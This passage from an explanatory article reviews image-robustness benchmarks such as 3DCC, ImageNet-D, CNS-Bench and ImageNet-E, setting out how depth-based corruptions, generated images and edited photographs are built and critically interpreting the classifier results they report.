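Doubling every distance has the same effect as doubling β, so the picture still shows physically correct fog, but at the wrong density. Tuning the fog until the whole collection reaches a chosen average SSIM can make the overall strength right, but individual photographs may still receive too much or too little fog.

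Close-ups could end up with far too much fog. Over 10 centimetres, fog with β = 0.1 removes only 1% of the contrast, so a photograph of a beetle on a leaf should hardly change. But a program that estimates only which object is farther away may treat the gap between beetle and leaf like the distance between a cow and a barn.

An error in the shift also changes the pattern of the fog, so no single fog density can correct the contrast at both 2 and 20 metres. In the last row of the table, the higher β restores the correct contrast at 2 metres, but the object at 20 metres remains more than twice as visible as it should be.

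Defocus blur is less sensitive to these errors. Its width depends on the difference between two inverse depths, |1/d − 1/f|, so an unknown shift cancels out and an unknown scale only makes the blur stronger or weaker. A program that works directly with MiDaS's inverse depth could therefore get the relative amounts of blur right without real distances. In this respect, the ImageNet results for near and far focus are more reliable than those for fog.

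### Training on depth-based corruptions

Researchers can also train models on corrupted images, a practice called data augmentation. Kar and colleagues tested this on surface-normal estimation, in which a model predicts the direction that the surface at each pixel faces. They started with DPT, a transformer network trained on Omnidata, and trained one version further on images altered with the ImageNet-C filters. They trained another version with depth-of-field, camera-motion and lighting corruptions as well. In the table, lower is better. The last column shows the angular error, in degrees, on ordinary photographs from OASIS, a collection not used to train any of the three models.

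| Training | ImageNet-C filters | 3DCC | After Effects | OASIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added corruptions | 6.43 | 6.13 | 7.84 | 24.42 |
| Filters | 5.78 | 5.94 | 6.50 | 23.67 |
| Filters and 3D corruptions | 5.32 | 5.42 | 4.94 | 24.65 |

Training with filters reduced the error on those filters by 10%, but the error on 3DCC by only 3%. This is probably the best evidence in the paper that depth-based corruptions test something the filters leave out. Adding 3D corruptions to the training cut the 3DCC error by a further 9%, from 5.94 to 5.42. It also reduced the error on the filters from 5.78 to 5.32, although more varied training images might have helped in any case.

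The error fell most, from 6.50 to 4.94 (24%), on images refocused with Adobe After Effects, a commercial editing program. These images contain only near- and far-focus effects, and the model had already been trained on focus effects made by another method. The result shows that the training transfers between two ways of simulating the same blur, but it is weaker evidence about real-world distortions in general.

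Adding 3D corruptions to the filter-based training raised the error on the OASIS photographs from 23.67 to 24.65 degrees. Kar and colleagues say that their method does not sacrifice performance on clean photographs. That is roughly true compared with the model trained without corruptions (24.42), but not compared with the filter-trained model. The researchers warn that OASIS results can vary a lot because people labelled only a few points in each photograph, so the rise may be partly chance. A further training step, which pushes a model's predictions for related tasks to agree, lowered the OASIS error to 23.89 but raised the After Effects error from 4.94 to 5.47.

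More varied training photographs helped about as much as the corruptions did. A DPT model trained only on Taskonomy had an error of 6.89 on 3DCC, and the Omnidata model's error was 11% lower, at 6.13. The filters and 3D corruptions together improved the Omnidata model by 12%. The two starting models also differed in their training settings, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that a developer with access to a much broader collection of photographs should try training on it as well as using simulated blur.

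Other ways of making models robust did less well. Kar and colleagues tested several on 3DCC, including randomly changing the artistic style of images, training on images altered to provoke mistakes, and combining multiple models. All of them improved on the baseline, but their errors stayed well above the baseline's error on unaltered images.

### Limits and use since 2022

Kar and colleagues describe 3DCC as an approximation whose realism is limited by the quality of its 3D data. They call its set of corruptions a starting point and say their experiments, mostly on surface normals and depth, were too small to be a full survey of robust models. They encourage others to test more models and create corruptions for particular fields.

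Most later work has taken up only the first suggestion. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) set up a public leaderboard of robust models. The project added ImageNet-3DCC in May 2022, partly to check whether models had overfitted to ImageNet-C. It still sorts the leaderboard by ImageNet-C results and gives ImageNet-3DCC results as additional information.

In 2026 researchers often use the benchmark to study test-time adaptation, in which a model keeps adjusting itself to the unlabelled images it receives after training. *IMSE* (2026) applies such a method to ImageNet-3DCC with ViT-Base, a common transformer classifier. *Not Every Correction Helps* (2026) uses the same classifier and runs through the corruptions ten times in a row to test whether the model eventually gets worse as it keeps adapting. This test uses only severity 5, where simulated camera movement is largest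 and inpainting has the most gaps to fill.

*IMSE* also describes ImageNet-3DCC as more challenging than the usual filters because it uses scene geometry, but the realism that depth adds does not necessarily make a test harder. In the surface-normal experiments, the DPT model without corruption training had a slightly lower error on 3DCC (6.13) than on the filters (6.43), and UNet, an older type of network, had a clearly lower error on 3DCC (7.08 against 8.15). Classifiers may behave differently.

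CrowdCC takes up the other suggestion and adapts depth effects to one field, crowd counting. Besides their depth-based haze, Hasan and Peng included a defocus that blurs the far part of a crowd. This defocus raised counting error by an average of 98.75% across all models, severities and datasets, more than any of the other 22 corruptions. The haze came third, at 84.46%. Both results make sense because the people farthest from the camera have the smallest heads in the image, and the models need fine detail to count them.

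The ranking does not show that depth made these corruptions harder. Highlight clipping, which turns the brightest areas plain white, came second at 86.21%, and Gaussian noise came fourth at 81.52%, though neither uses depth. Severity levels in CrowdCC are also not comparable across corruptions, so a slightly weaker defocus could have ranked lower. One could test the effect of depth directly by applying a uniform blur and a far-field blur of equal average strength to the same photographs, then comparing the counting errors separately for near and distant people.

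## The case for generating test images from text prompts

Filters and depth-based corruptions start from an existing photograph, so they can change how a scene looks but not what is in it. With a text-to-image model, researchers can change the scene itself, such as a backpack's background ("a backpack in the wheat field"), its material ("a backpack made of leather") or the weather ("a backpack in the snow"). They can try any combination they can describe in a sentence, including ones that people rarely photograph.

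Generated images also take few resources to produce. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) generated 420,000 images for *CNS-Bench* in about 350 hours of graphics-processor time, or three seconds per image. They spent another 2,000 hours on preparation and discarded more than half of the images, so each one they kept took about 44 seconds. By comparison, 5,982 people helped to collect ObjectNet, a test set of photographs with deliberately varied backgrounds.

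Searching the web is a poor substitute for generating images when the scene is rare. In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) asked paid workers to pick images that showed a given object or setting. The workers picked generated images more often than Bing search results. Images from LAION, a very large collection of captioned web images, showed the setting about as often as generated images did but more often lacked the object.

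The drawback is that a prompt controls only what it mentions. The generator fills in everything else, from the camera angle to the style of backpack. ImageNet*, ImageNet-D and CNS-Bench handle this differently, so their scores mean different things.

### ImageNet*: new words for ImageNet's objects

Stable Diffusion mostly generates empty plates when given the prompt "a photo of a plate", whereas plates in ImageNet usually hold food. The newts and arch bridges it generates also look different from ImageNet's. A classifier might fail on such images regardless of the background. Vendrow and colleagues therefore use textual inversion, a method that gives the generator a new word for each ImageNet category.

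Before a text-to-image model uses a prompt, it turns each word into a list of numbers called an embedding. Textual inversion adds an invented word, written S here, and searches for the embedding that best captures a set of pictures. For golden retrievers, it works like this:

1. The program takes ImageNet's training photographs of golden retrievers and pairs them with prompts such as "a photo of a S".
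2. It adds random noise to a photograph, and the diffusion model predicts that noise with the help of the prompt.
3. It compares the prediction with the noise it added, then adjusts the embedding of S to reduce the error. Nothing else in the model changes.
4. It repeats this for 3,000 steps.

In symbols, the program looks for the embedding v that minimises the average of

‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, v)‖²

where ε is the added noise, x_t the noisy photograph, t the noise level and ε_θ the model's prediction.

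Because the rest of the model stays the same, the learned word S can be used in a prompt like any other noun, as in "a photo of a S on the beach". Vendrow and colleagues published 1,000 such words, one for each ImageNet category. They also learned words for aircraft types and pet breeds, which allowed prompts, such as "through the clouds", that would make no sense for most ImageNet objects.

Dünkel and colleagues later tested how much the method helps by generating pictures of 100 ImageNet categories, once with the ordinary category names and once with learned words, and comparing both sets with real ImageNet photographs. They used the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of two image sets as a neural network encodes them and is lower when the sets are more alike. The learned words reduced the distance from 33.8 to 27.1 and raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 68% to 74%,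 but the generated pictures were still distinguishable from ImageNet.

The ImageNet* benchmark applies 23 changes to these objects:

| Type | Changes |
|---|---|
| Background | Grass, beach, forest, water, road, rocks |
| Weather | Snow, rain, fog |
| Lighting | Bright sunlight, dusk, night, studio lighting |
| Colour | Blue, green, red, yellow, orange |
| Added object | A person, a flower |
| Style | Oil painting, pencil sketch, embroidery |

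An automatic filter based on CLIP then discards pictures that seem to lack the object or the change. It keeps 30% to 90% of the pictures, depending on the change.

Vendrow and colleagues describe the effect of each change with two numbers. The absolute impact is the average drop in accuracy from plain generated pictures ("a photo of a S") to changed ones. Since a generator made both sets, any artificial look they share should largely cancel out. The second number is the slope of the best-fitting line on a graph where each point is a classifier, with its accuracy on plain pictures on one axis and its accuracy on changed pictures on the other.

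Suppose two classifiers score 80% and 90% on plain pictures, 65% and 75% on pictures of objects in water, and 68% and 72% on pictures of objects under studio lighting. Both changes lower accuracy by 15 points on average, but the 10-point gap between the classifiers stays the same in water and shrinks to 4 points under studio lighting. The slope of accuracy on the changed pictures against accuracy on plain pictures is therefore 1 for water and 0.4 for studio lighting.

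In the real results, water and studio lighting had similar average impacts, but water had the higher slope. In general, slopes were higher for backgrounds than for lighting, with object attributes such as colour in between. This suggests to developers that choosing a classifier with higher ordinary accuracy will help more with unfamiliar backgrounds than with unfamiliar lighting. Pencil sketches and embroidery were far from all the other changes on the graph.

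Comparing accuracy drops across types of change requires some caution, because the filter removes more pictures for some changes than for others. Vendrow and colleagues count a category only if at least five of its pictures survive the filter, and they measure plain and changed accuracy on the same categories, so each drop is fair in itself. But the results for embroidery and studio lighting may cover different categories, which could explain part of the difference between their drops.

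Other researchers have since used the same idea for training. *Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing* (Liang, Tureci and colleagues, 2026) adapts a diffusion model to a particular dataset and generates the dataset's objects in rare settings. These images are meant to help classifiers with cases such as a beach ball on a road.

### ImageNet-D: many combinations, few survivors

Zhang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2.1 with ordinary category names. They paired each of the 113 categories that ImageNet and ObjectNet share with 547 nuisances from Broden, a labelled image collection, for a total of 61,811 combinations.

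| Nuisance | Number | Example prompt | Images kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 468 | A backpack in the wheat field | 3,764 |
| Texture | 47 | A knitted backpack | 498 |
| Material | 32 | A backpack made of leather | 573 |

Most of the generated pictures were easy to classify. A large version of CLIP, ViT-L/14, labelled 94% to 96% of them correctly, compared with 75% of ImageNet photographs. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept only pictures that four surrogate models (three versions of CLIP and a ResNet-50) all mislabelled, and people then checked the labels. Because the final 4,835 images were selected for these failures, scores on them do not show how often a model fails on unusual scenes in general.

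The table gives some of the 2024 results. Backgrounds make up 78% of the images and so dominate the overall score.

| Model | Possible answers | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-D (%) | Accuracy drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | All categories | 67.7 | 12.6 | 55.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | All categories | 72.1 | 12.0 | 60.1 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | All categories | 68.0 | 21.9 | 46.1 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Two | 88.8 | 72.0 | 16.8 |
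| LLaVA | Two | 79.3 | 49.7 | 29.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Two | 89.1 | 72.0 | 17.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 13B | Two | 86.8 | 72.9 | 13.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 34B | Two | 85.8 | 64.8 | 21.1 |

The last five are vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture in free text. These answers are hard to mark because they may not match any name on the category list. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked for the main object and offered two options: the true category and the wrong category that CLIP ViT-L/14 considered most likely. As one of the surrogates, this CLIP model had mislabelled every picture in the set, so the wrong option is always the answer it gave. For the bench in the swimming pool, the choice would be between "bench" and "swimming trunks".

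Guessing between two options is right 50% of the time, while guessing among the 113 categories is right less than 1% of the time. The table therefore does not show that MiniGPT-4 recognises six times as many of these objects as ResNet-101. ResNet-101 would probably score much higher if it, too, had only two options.

The vision-language scores are easier to interpret after a rough correction for guessing. If a model can identify the correct answer for a share k of the images and picks at random between two options for the rest, its accuracy is p = k + (1 − k) ÷ 2, so k = 2p − 1. For MiniGPT-4, k is about 44% on ImageNet-D and 78% on ImageNet. That 34-point difference is twice the published drop in accuracy. For LLaVA, k is about zero on ImageNet-D.

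The 50% baseline for guessing assumes that a model that can't identify the right answer picks each option equally often. But one model had already chosen the wrong option by mistake, and others may favor it too. LLaVA scored 40.5% on textures and 36.3% on materials, and the 34B version of LLaVA-NeXT scored 46.7% on textures, all below the baseline.

Zhang and colleagues point out that LLaVA-NeXT scored lower than LLaVA-1.5, although it does better on other tests. But only the 34B version scored lower. The 13B version scored slightly higher than LLaVA-1.5, so the result is stronger evidence about the 34B model than about the newer generation.

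A separate experiment suggests that ImageNet-D tests something that filters don't. Zhang and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 with four variants trained in ways that lowered their mCE on ImageNet-C by 3 to 11 points. None of the variants beat the original model's 10.2% accuracy on ImageNet-D. Scores this low had little room to fall, however, and the test was hard for any ResNet-50 variant because a ResNet-50 had been used to help choose the pictures.

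The pictures that the surrogate models labelled correctly were useful for training. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 further on about 111,000 of them, which raised its accuracy on ImageNet-D from 8.6% to 27.9%. Some of that gain may come from familiarity with Stable Diffusion's pictures. But its accuracy on ObjectNet's real photographs also rose, from 21.5% to 26.1%, while training on the same number of extra ImageNet photographs raised it only to 24.8%. The network evidently learned something about unusual scenes from the generated pictures that it could not learn from ImageNet.

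### CNS-Bench: turning up the snow

A prompt either mentions snow or leaves it out, but real snow ranges from a few flakes to a blizzard. Changing the prompt may also rearrange the whole picture. CNS-Bench is designed to add a nuisance such as snow gradually while keeping the object in place.

It does this with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A neural network stores what it has learned in large tables of numbers called weight matrices. LoRA leaves a matrix W as it is and adds a small correction:

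W_new = W + s × B × A

B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. If B has four columns and A has four rows, the correction needs only 8,000. When the scale s is zero, the model is unchanged, and higher values strengthen the effect.

To make a snow slider for huskies, Dünkel and colleagues use two descriptions: c is "husky" and c₊ is "husky in heavy snow". They train the correction so that the model, given only c, moves towards pictures that fit both:

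p_new(X | c) ∝ p(X | c) × p(X | c₊)^η

Here p(X | c) is the probability that the original model generates picture X from description c, and η sets how strongly the new model is pushed towards snow. In practice, the training program adds the original model's noise predictions for the two descriptions and adjusts B and A until the new model's prediction for "husky" matches the sum. Each slider handles one category and one change, so 100 categories and 14 changes required 1,400 sliders. The categories again use words learned by textual inversion.

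Stable Diffusion 2.0 generates each picture in 100 steps. The slider is off for the first 25 steps, which set the rough layout, and on for the other 75, so the husky keeps much the same position and shape as the snow gets heavier. Dünkel and colleagues generate all six images in a series from the same random noise, with slider scales from 0 to 2.5 in increments of 0.5.

The changes consist of eight styles and six kinds of weather or airborne dust:

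- **Style:** cartoon, plush toy, pencil sketch, painting, sculpture, graffiti, video game and tattoo
- **Weather and dust:** snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm

After automatic filtering, 192,168 images remain, with 32,028 at each scale.

When people looked at a sample of the images, they could clearly identify the snow in 24% of those at scale 1, 49% at 1.5, 76% at 2 and 84% at 2.5. A high score at scale 0.5 or 1 is therefore weak evidence of robustness, because many of those pictures look almost unaltered.

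### Failure points

A series of pictures with increasing snow makes it possible to record when a classifier first goes wrong. Dünkel and colleagues call this the failure point:

failure point = the smallest s for which f(X(s)) ≠ c

X(s) is the picture at scale s, f is the classifier and c is the correct label. If a classifier recognises a husky at scales 0, 0.5 and 1 but calls it a wolf at 1.5, the failure point is 1.5, even if it gets the label right again at 2. The benchmark only has pictures at intervals of 0.5, so the true failure point could be anywhere between 1 and 1.5.

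Models with the same average can differ in how their failure points are distributed. In this invented example, two classifiers label five series of pictures, and after its first mistake in a series, each classifier gets every later picture wrong.

| Correct labels at scale | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 52% |
| Model B | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 52% |

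Model A fails on four series at scale 1.5, while model B's failures are spread out. Model A is the better choice for a place with light snow, and model B is better for moderate snow.

Both patterns appear in the real results. Failures accumulate gradually under snow, but many classifiers fail abruptly on cartoons, at around 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that the classifiers may be predicting "comic book", which is also an ImageNet category. If so, some of these failures reflect ImageNet's choice of labels, because "comic book" is a fair description of a cartoon.

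### What CNS-Bench found

Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers. The table shows the accuracy of five of them, averaged over all 14 changes.

| Model | Scale 0 (%) | Scale 1.5 (%) | Scale 2 (%) | Scale 2.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91 | 85 | 80 | 72 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 93 | 89 | 85 | 79 |
| DeiT3-B | 91 | 88 | 84 | 79 |
| DINOv2-L | 92 | 91 | 89 | 86 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 87 | 86 | 85 | 82 |

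Accuracy drops are far smaller on CNS-Bench than on ImageNet-D, mainly because CNS-Bench doesn't select images that models get wrong. DINOv2 and CLIP lose the least accuracy of the five, but the filter used to select images also relied on them, which may have favoured them.

For an overall score, Dünkel and colleagues use a version of the Relative mCE in which AlexNet scores 1 instead of 100. VMamba, which uses a newer design called a state-space model, scored 0.574, ahead of the transformer DeiT3-B (0.610), ConvNeXt-B (0.686) and ResNet-152 (0.790). Dünkel and colleagues conclude that state-space models are more robust than transformers and convolutional networks.

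The evidence for that conclusion is weak because the comparison included only one state-space model. The training recipe made a much bigger difference. ViT-B/16, a transformer about the same size as DeiT3-B but trained with an older recipe, scored 0.926. The gap between these two transformers is almost nine times the gap between DeiT3-B and VMamba.

Dünkel and colleagues also report that self-supervised pre-training, in which a network first learns from images without labels, improves robustness more than supervised training on a larger dataset does. Supervised training on the larger dataset scored 0.722, where lower is better. Of the three self-supervised methods, MoCov3 (0.669) and DINOv1 (given in the paper as both 0.636 and 0.676) did better, while MAE (0.732) did slightly worse.

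Larger models had no robustness advantage once a partial correlation controlled for accuracy on unaltered pictures. Larger versions of DeiT3 were mostly more robust, with scores falling from 0.747 for the small version to 0.574 for the large one (lower is better), but they were generally also more accurate on unaltered pictures.

### Newer generators and multimodal models

ImageNet-D and CNS-Bench use 2022 versions of Stable Diffusion. A newer version, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, can follow more detailed prompts. *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses it to place several objects in one scene. The paper's benchmark, STRANGE-Bench, tests whether a model still finds an object when its surroundings are unusual, such as a toaster next to a giraffe.

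To decide what counts as unusual, they use COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object. For objects i and j, they calculate the normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(i, j) = log[p(i, j) ÷ (p(i) × p(j))] ÷ [−log p(i, j)]

where p(i) is the share of photographs that contain i, and p(i, j) the share that contain both. Suppose 4% of photographs show a dog, 2% a frisbee and 0.5% both. Chance alone would put them together in 0.08%, so the pair is typical, with a score of 0.35. If only 0.02% showed both, the score would be −0.16 and the pair would be unusual.

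A small language model or a simple program arranges the objects in a scene and writes a caption that gives each one's position, and Stable Diffusion generates a picture from the caption. Automatic checks keep 44.6% of the pictures, leaving 5,523 scenes. The models being tested have to find or name all the objects in a scene, so their scores are not comparable with those on ImageNet-D or CNS-Bench.

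| Model | Typical company | Unusual company | Never together in COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 93.3 | 90.9 | 92.4 |
| Co-DINO (ResNet-50) | 88.2 | 81.9 | 83.3 |
| DINOv3, fine-tuned | 89.7 | 67.5 | 62.6 |

Grounding DINO and Co-DINO draw boxes around objects and are scored by average precision. DINOv3 only names the objects and is scored by F1, which penalises both missed objects and wrongly named ones.

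Unusual surrounding objects hardly affect Grounding DINO, but they strongly affect DINOv3, and the effect grows as more objects are added. DINOv3 scored about 92 with only the main object in the picture, 88.6 with four typical objects added, and 48.0 with four unusual ones. In an earlier version of the test, the share of main objects that people named fell by only one point between single objects and never-seen combinations, compared with 31 points for DINOv3.

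The weakness also appears in photographs, but it is smaller. On COCO, the same DINOv3 model scored 5.5 points lower when objects appeared alongside unusual objects than alongside typical ones, compared with 22.2 points lower in the generated scenes. Training on images with extra objects pasted in, with an existing method called XPaste, removed the gap in the generated scenes but only reduced it to 4.1 points in photographs. Gairola and colleagues also tested LLaVA-OneVision, a multimodal language model. Its gaps were smaller than DINOv3's and did not grow with the number of objects.

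Researchers have also started using commercial generators. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) presents a benchmark that includes pictures generated or edited with Google's Gemini. The benchmark tests whether vision-language models rely on the picture or on what they learned to expect in training.

In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice questions to test large commercial models on generated pictures with a misleading cue, such as an umbrella on a sunny day. They found 124 such cues among mistakes that GPT-4o had made on existing benchmarks, then generated ten pictures for each with Stable Diffusion.

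| Model | Generated pictures with the cue (%) | Ordinary benchmark questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 51.5 | 82.0 |
| o3 | 50.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4o | 47.0 | 82.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.4 | 78.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.6 | 80.6 |
| Random guessing | 40.7 | 40.7 |

Newer models have since replaced all five. As with ImageNet-D, the scores are low partly by design, because the researchers included a cue only if it lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max by at least 30 points. The ordinary questions come from existing benchmarks, so the columns also differ in more than the cue. The researchers generated matching pictures without the cue, and accuracy on those would be a fairer comparison.

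A better prompt recovered some of the loss. In a separate run, GPT-4o scored 42.9% with a plain question and 58.1% when asked to describe possible misleading features and then answer without relying on them. So for at least some of the pictures, the model could recognise the relevant part of the scene but gave the misleading features too much weight.

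## The case for editing real photographs

Researchers can change one thing in a labelled photograph and use the original as the control, rather than let a generator decide everything the prompt leaves out. If a classifier recognises a goldfinch on a branch but mislabels it after an editor replaces the branch, the bird's pose and the camera angle can't explain the mistake, because they are the same in both pictures.

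Editing works only if it does no other damage. An edit can leave rough outlines or smeared patches, or slightly alter the object, and a classifier may react to these instead of the new background. Careful researchers therefore add a reconstruction control, in which they run the photograph through the editing process without the intended change and measure how much accuracy still falls.

### Cut-and-paste backgrounds

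An older benchmark, ImageNet-9, shows how much a control can matter. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, with 450 test photographs in each. They cut out the objects with the GrabCut algorithm and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. The background comes from a random class in the Mixed-Rand version, so a dog may appear on a coral reef, and from another photograph of the same class in Mixed-Same.

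A ResNet-50 labelled 96.2% of the originals correctly, 82.3% of the Mixed-Same pictures, which have backgrounds of the right class, and 76.3% of the Mixed-Rand pictures, which have random backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues attribute only about 6 points of the 20-point drop to the class of the background, because that is the difference between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand. The 14-point drop from the originals to Mixed-Same has several possible causes, including ragged edges, traces of the old scene around the outline, and a new scene that differs from the original although its class matches.

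Xiao and colleagues also made background-only pictures, in which a strip of the surrounding scene covers the object. They avoided learned inpainting because a model filling a gap in a picture of a flower might put an insect there. The later benchmarks carry this risk in exchange for more natural pictures. *ImageNet-BG* (Piekarek and Szyc, 2025) still uses cut-and-paste, placing objects on photographs of real scenes, on textures and on plain backgrounds.

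### ImageNet-E: keeping the animal and redrawing the scene

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-E*, replaced pasting with a diffusion model that blends object and background together. They chose 373 animal categories, because animals tend to appear against less cluttered backgrounds, and took masks from ImageNet-S, a collection that marks which pixels belong to the object. To edit a background, the program works as follows:

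1. It adds random noise to the whole photograph, but not enough to erase the layout of the scene.
2. The diffusion model removes a little of the noise, and the program estimates what the finished picture would look like.
3. The program measures the complexity of that picture and nudges the background towards a higher or lower value.
4. It takes a fresh copy of the original photograph, adds the amount of noise that belongs to this stage, and copies the object from it into the edited picture.
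5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the noise is gone, 50 times in all.

Step 4 uses the mask M, which is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere:

x_new = M × x_object + (1 − M) × x_background

By the last round, the copied object has almost no noise, so its pixels are nearly identical to those the camera recorded. Blending in every round, instead of once at the end, allows the model to fit the background to the object's edges.

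The complexity in step 3 is

L = Σ |A(F(x))|

F is the Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine stripes. A is the strength of each pattern. These strengths add up to a low total for a picture of a plain sky and a high total for a picture of a thicket. Li and colleagues first tried counting only the fine patterns, but this mostly made the backgrounds noisy.

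A setting called λ controls how the program changes the background's complexity. The background becomes more complex at λ = 20 and simpler at λ = −20. At λ = 0, the program adds and removes noise without steering the result, which serves as the reconstruction control. Of two further background edits, one uses a random background from another ImageNet photograph, and the other, called adversarial, steers the background towards whatever makes a classifier fail.

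To change an animal's size, position or direction, the program first removes it and fills the gap by inpainting. It then resizes, moves or rotates the cut-out and blends it back in over 25 rounds. Resizing by a factor s moves each pixel from p to m + s × (p − m), where m is the centre of the object, so with s = 0.5 a wingtip 60 pixels from the centre ends up 30 pixels from it. For resized objects, the Fréchet inception distance from real photographs was 32.59 with blending, compared with 50.64 for plain pasting.

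ImageNet-E applies 11 edits, including the control, to each of 4,352 photographs, for a total of 47,872 images. The table gives the accuracy drop in percentage points for four of the 16 models in the main results. CLIP is zero-shot here, meaning it was not trained on ImageNet's labels.

| Edit | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ConvNeXt-B | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Accuracy before editing (%)* | *92.69* | *95.38* | *96.42* | *80.01* |
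| Reconstruction control | 1.97 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 4.88 |
| Simpler background | 7.30 | 5.32 | 3.75 | 11.56 |
| More complex background | 13.35 | 8.43 | 4.86 | 15.28 |
| Background from another photograph | 13.34 | 10.98 | 6.04 | 20.09 |
| Adversarial background | 29.92 | 26.60 | 16.49 | 36.14 |
| Object as large as possible | 2.71 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 3.33 |
| Object fills 10% of the image | 7.25 | 4.00 | 2.25 | 12.67 |
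| Object fills 8% | 10.51 | 6.30 | 3.36 | 15.77 |
| Object fills 5% | 21.26 | 14.51 | 9.47 | 25.31 |
| Object fills 5%, random position | 26.46 | 18.82 | 12.40 | 28.87 |
| Random rotation | 25.12 | 14.95 | 13.01 | 21.57 |

The published average drops in accuracy are 9.23 points for more complex backgrounds and 18.34 points for objects that fill 5% of the image. In a 224 × 224 pixel image, such an object covers about the same area as a square 50 pixels wide. A person can still recognise it, according to Li and colleagues, but the classifier has much less detail to use.

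The reconstruction control costs the 14 ordinary ImageNet classifiers between 0.7 and 2.1 points, so the process itself explains little of their larger drops. It matters more for CLIP, which loses 4.88. Subtracting the control from the drop for complex backgrounds leaves 10.4 points for CLIP and 11.4 for ResNet-50, which reverses their order. (The subtraction assumes that the two effects simply add up.)

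### What the ImageNet-E edits measure

Li and colleagues chose to vary background complexity because they expected objects to be easier to see against simple backgrounds. The results only partly support this. Averaged over the 16 models, simpler backgrounds also lowered accuracy, by 6.5 points, but they should have raised it if complexity were all that mattered. Most of the loss of accuracy therefore seems to come from making the background either simpler or more complex than the original, and higher complexity adds perhaps 3 points to the loss.

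Moving the object to a random place accounts for only about 5 of the 26.46 points that ResNet-50 loses in the position test. The program moves only objects that it has already shrunk to 5%, and shrinking alone lowers ResNet-50's score by 21.26 points. The combined loss can make position look like the worst of the ordinary edits. Across all 16 models, the move itself adds between 3 and 5.5 points to the loss.

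Detectors show a similar pattern. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) moved, resized or rotated one object at a time in COCO photographs and tested five object detectors. For each type of edit, they combined average precision over all strengths into a score relative to the unedited photographs, where 1 means no loss. The score was 0.94 for moving an object, 0.81 for shrinking it and 0.57 for rotating it. Enlarging an object slightly improved detection, with a score of 1.05.

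Size and background probably also interact. *Corner Cases* (Fatima et al., 2025) found that most of the pretrained models it tested relied heavily on misleading background features when the object was small and far from the centre. Some of the accuracy loss that ImageNet-E records under "size" may therefore come from the background, which fills 95% of the picture when the object is shrunk to 5%.

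The λ = 0 control does not cover the size edits, because it never removes the animal or fills a gap. Making the object as large as possible is a better control, since it uses the full removal and blending process, and the ordinary classifiers lose only 0.6 to 3.5 points. It is still a lenient check, because a large object hides most of the inpainted area that a small one would expose.

Animals are a narrow sample, so Li and colleagues repeated the background and size edits on 10,919 photographs from 919 categories. Accuracy fell by an average of 12.22 points when backgrounds were edited and 22.21 points when sizes were edited, so the weakness extends beyond animals. They also used the results to improve a ResNet-50 by swapping backgrounds at random during training. Its accuracy rose from 77.5% to 79.0% on ordinary ImageNet photographs and from 83.7% to 85.0% on ImageNet-E. The similar gains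 suggest that the training improved the classifier overall more than it reduced its dependence on backgrounds. Some networks that other researchers had trained for robustness did worse on ImageNet-E than the ordinary version.

### LANCE: editing through a caption

ImageNet-E needs a mask for every photograph and offers a fixed set of edits. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a language model to suggest edits. The method has three stages.

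**Caption.** A captioning model, BLIP-2, describes the photograph in at least 20 words.

To rewrite the caption, a language model changes one element: the subject, an object, an adjective, the background or the domain (for instance, from a photograph to a painting or sculpture). Prabhu and colleagues collected about 600 example rewrites from GPT-3.5 and trained the much smaller LLaMA-7B to imitate them. A filter then discards any rewrite whose new words are too close in meaning to the photograph's label, because the edit could change the correct answer, or to the words they replace, because the edit would change almost nothing.

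Stable Diffusion then edits the photograph to match the new caption. This is the difficult stage, because everything else in the picture has to stay the same. The program first runs the denoising steps backwards to look for the noise from which the model would regenerate the original photograph. Guidance, which strengthens the caption's effect, also magnifies small errors in this search, so the steps drift away from the photograph.

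Null-text inversion corrects the drift. For the estimate without text that guidance needs, the model uses the embedding of an empty caption, written ∅. At each step k the program adjusts this embedding to minimise

‖z_(k−1) − S(ẑ_k, ∅_k, c)‖²

where z_(k−1) is the point that the path should reach next, ẑ_k the current point, c the original caption and S one denoising step. The caption and the model stay as they are.

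The program then denoises again from the same starting noise with the edited caption. For part of the process, it reuses the attention maps from the original run, which record how the parts of the picture relate to one another and to the words. This technique, called prompt-to-prompt, preserves the layout. Reusing the maps for too long blocks the edit, and changing the background requires stopping the reuse earlier than changing an adjective does. LANCE therefore tries several settings and checks the results with CLIP.

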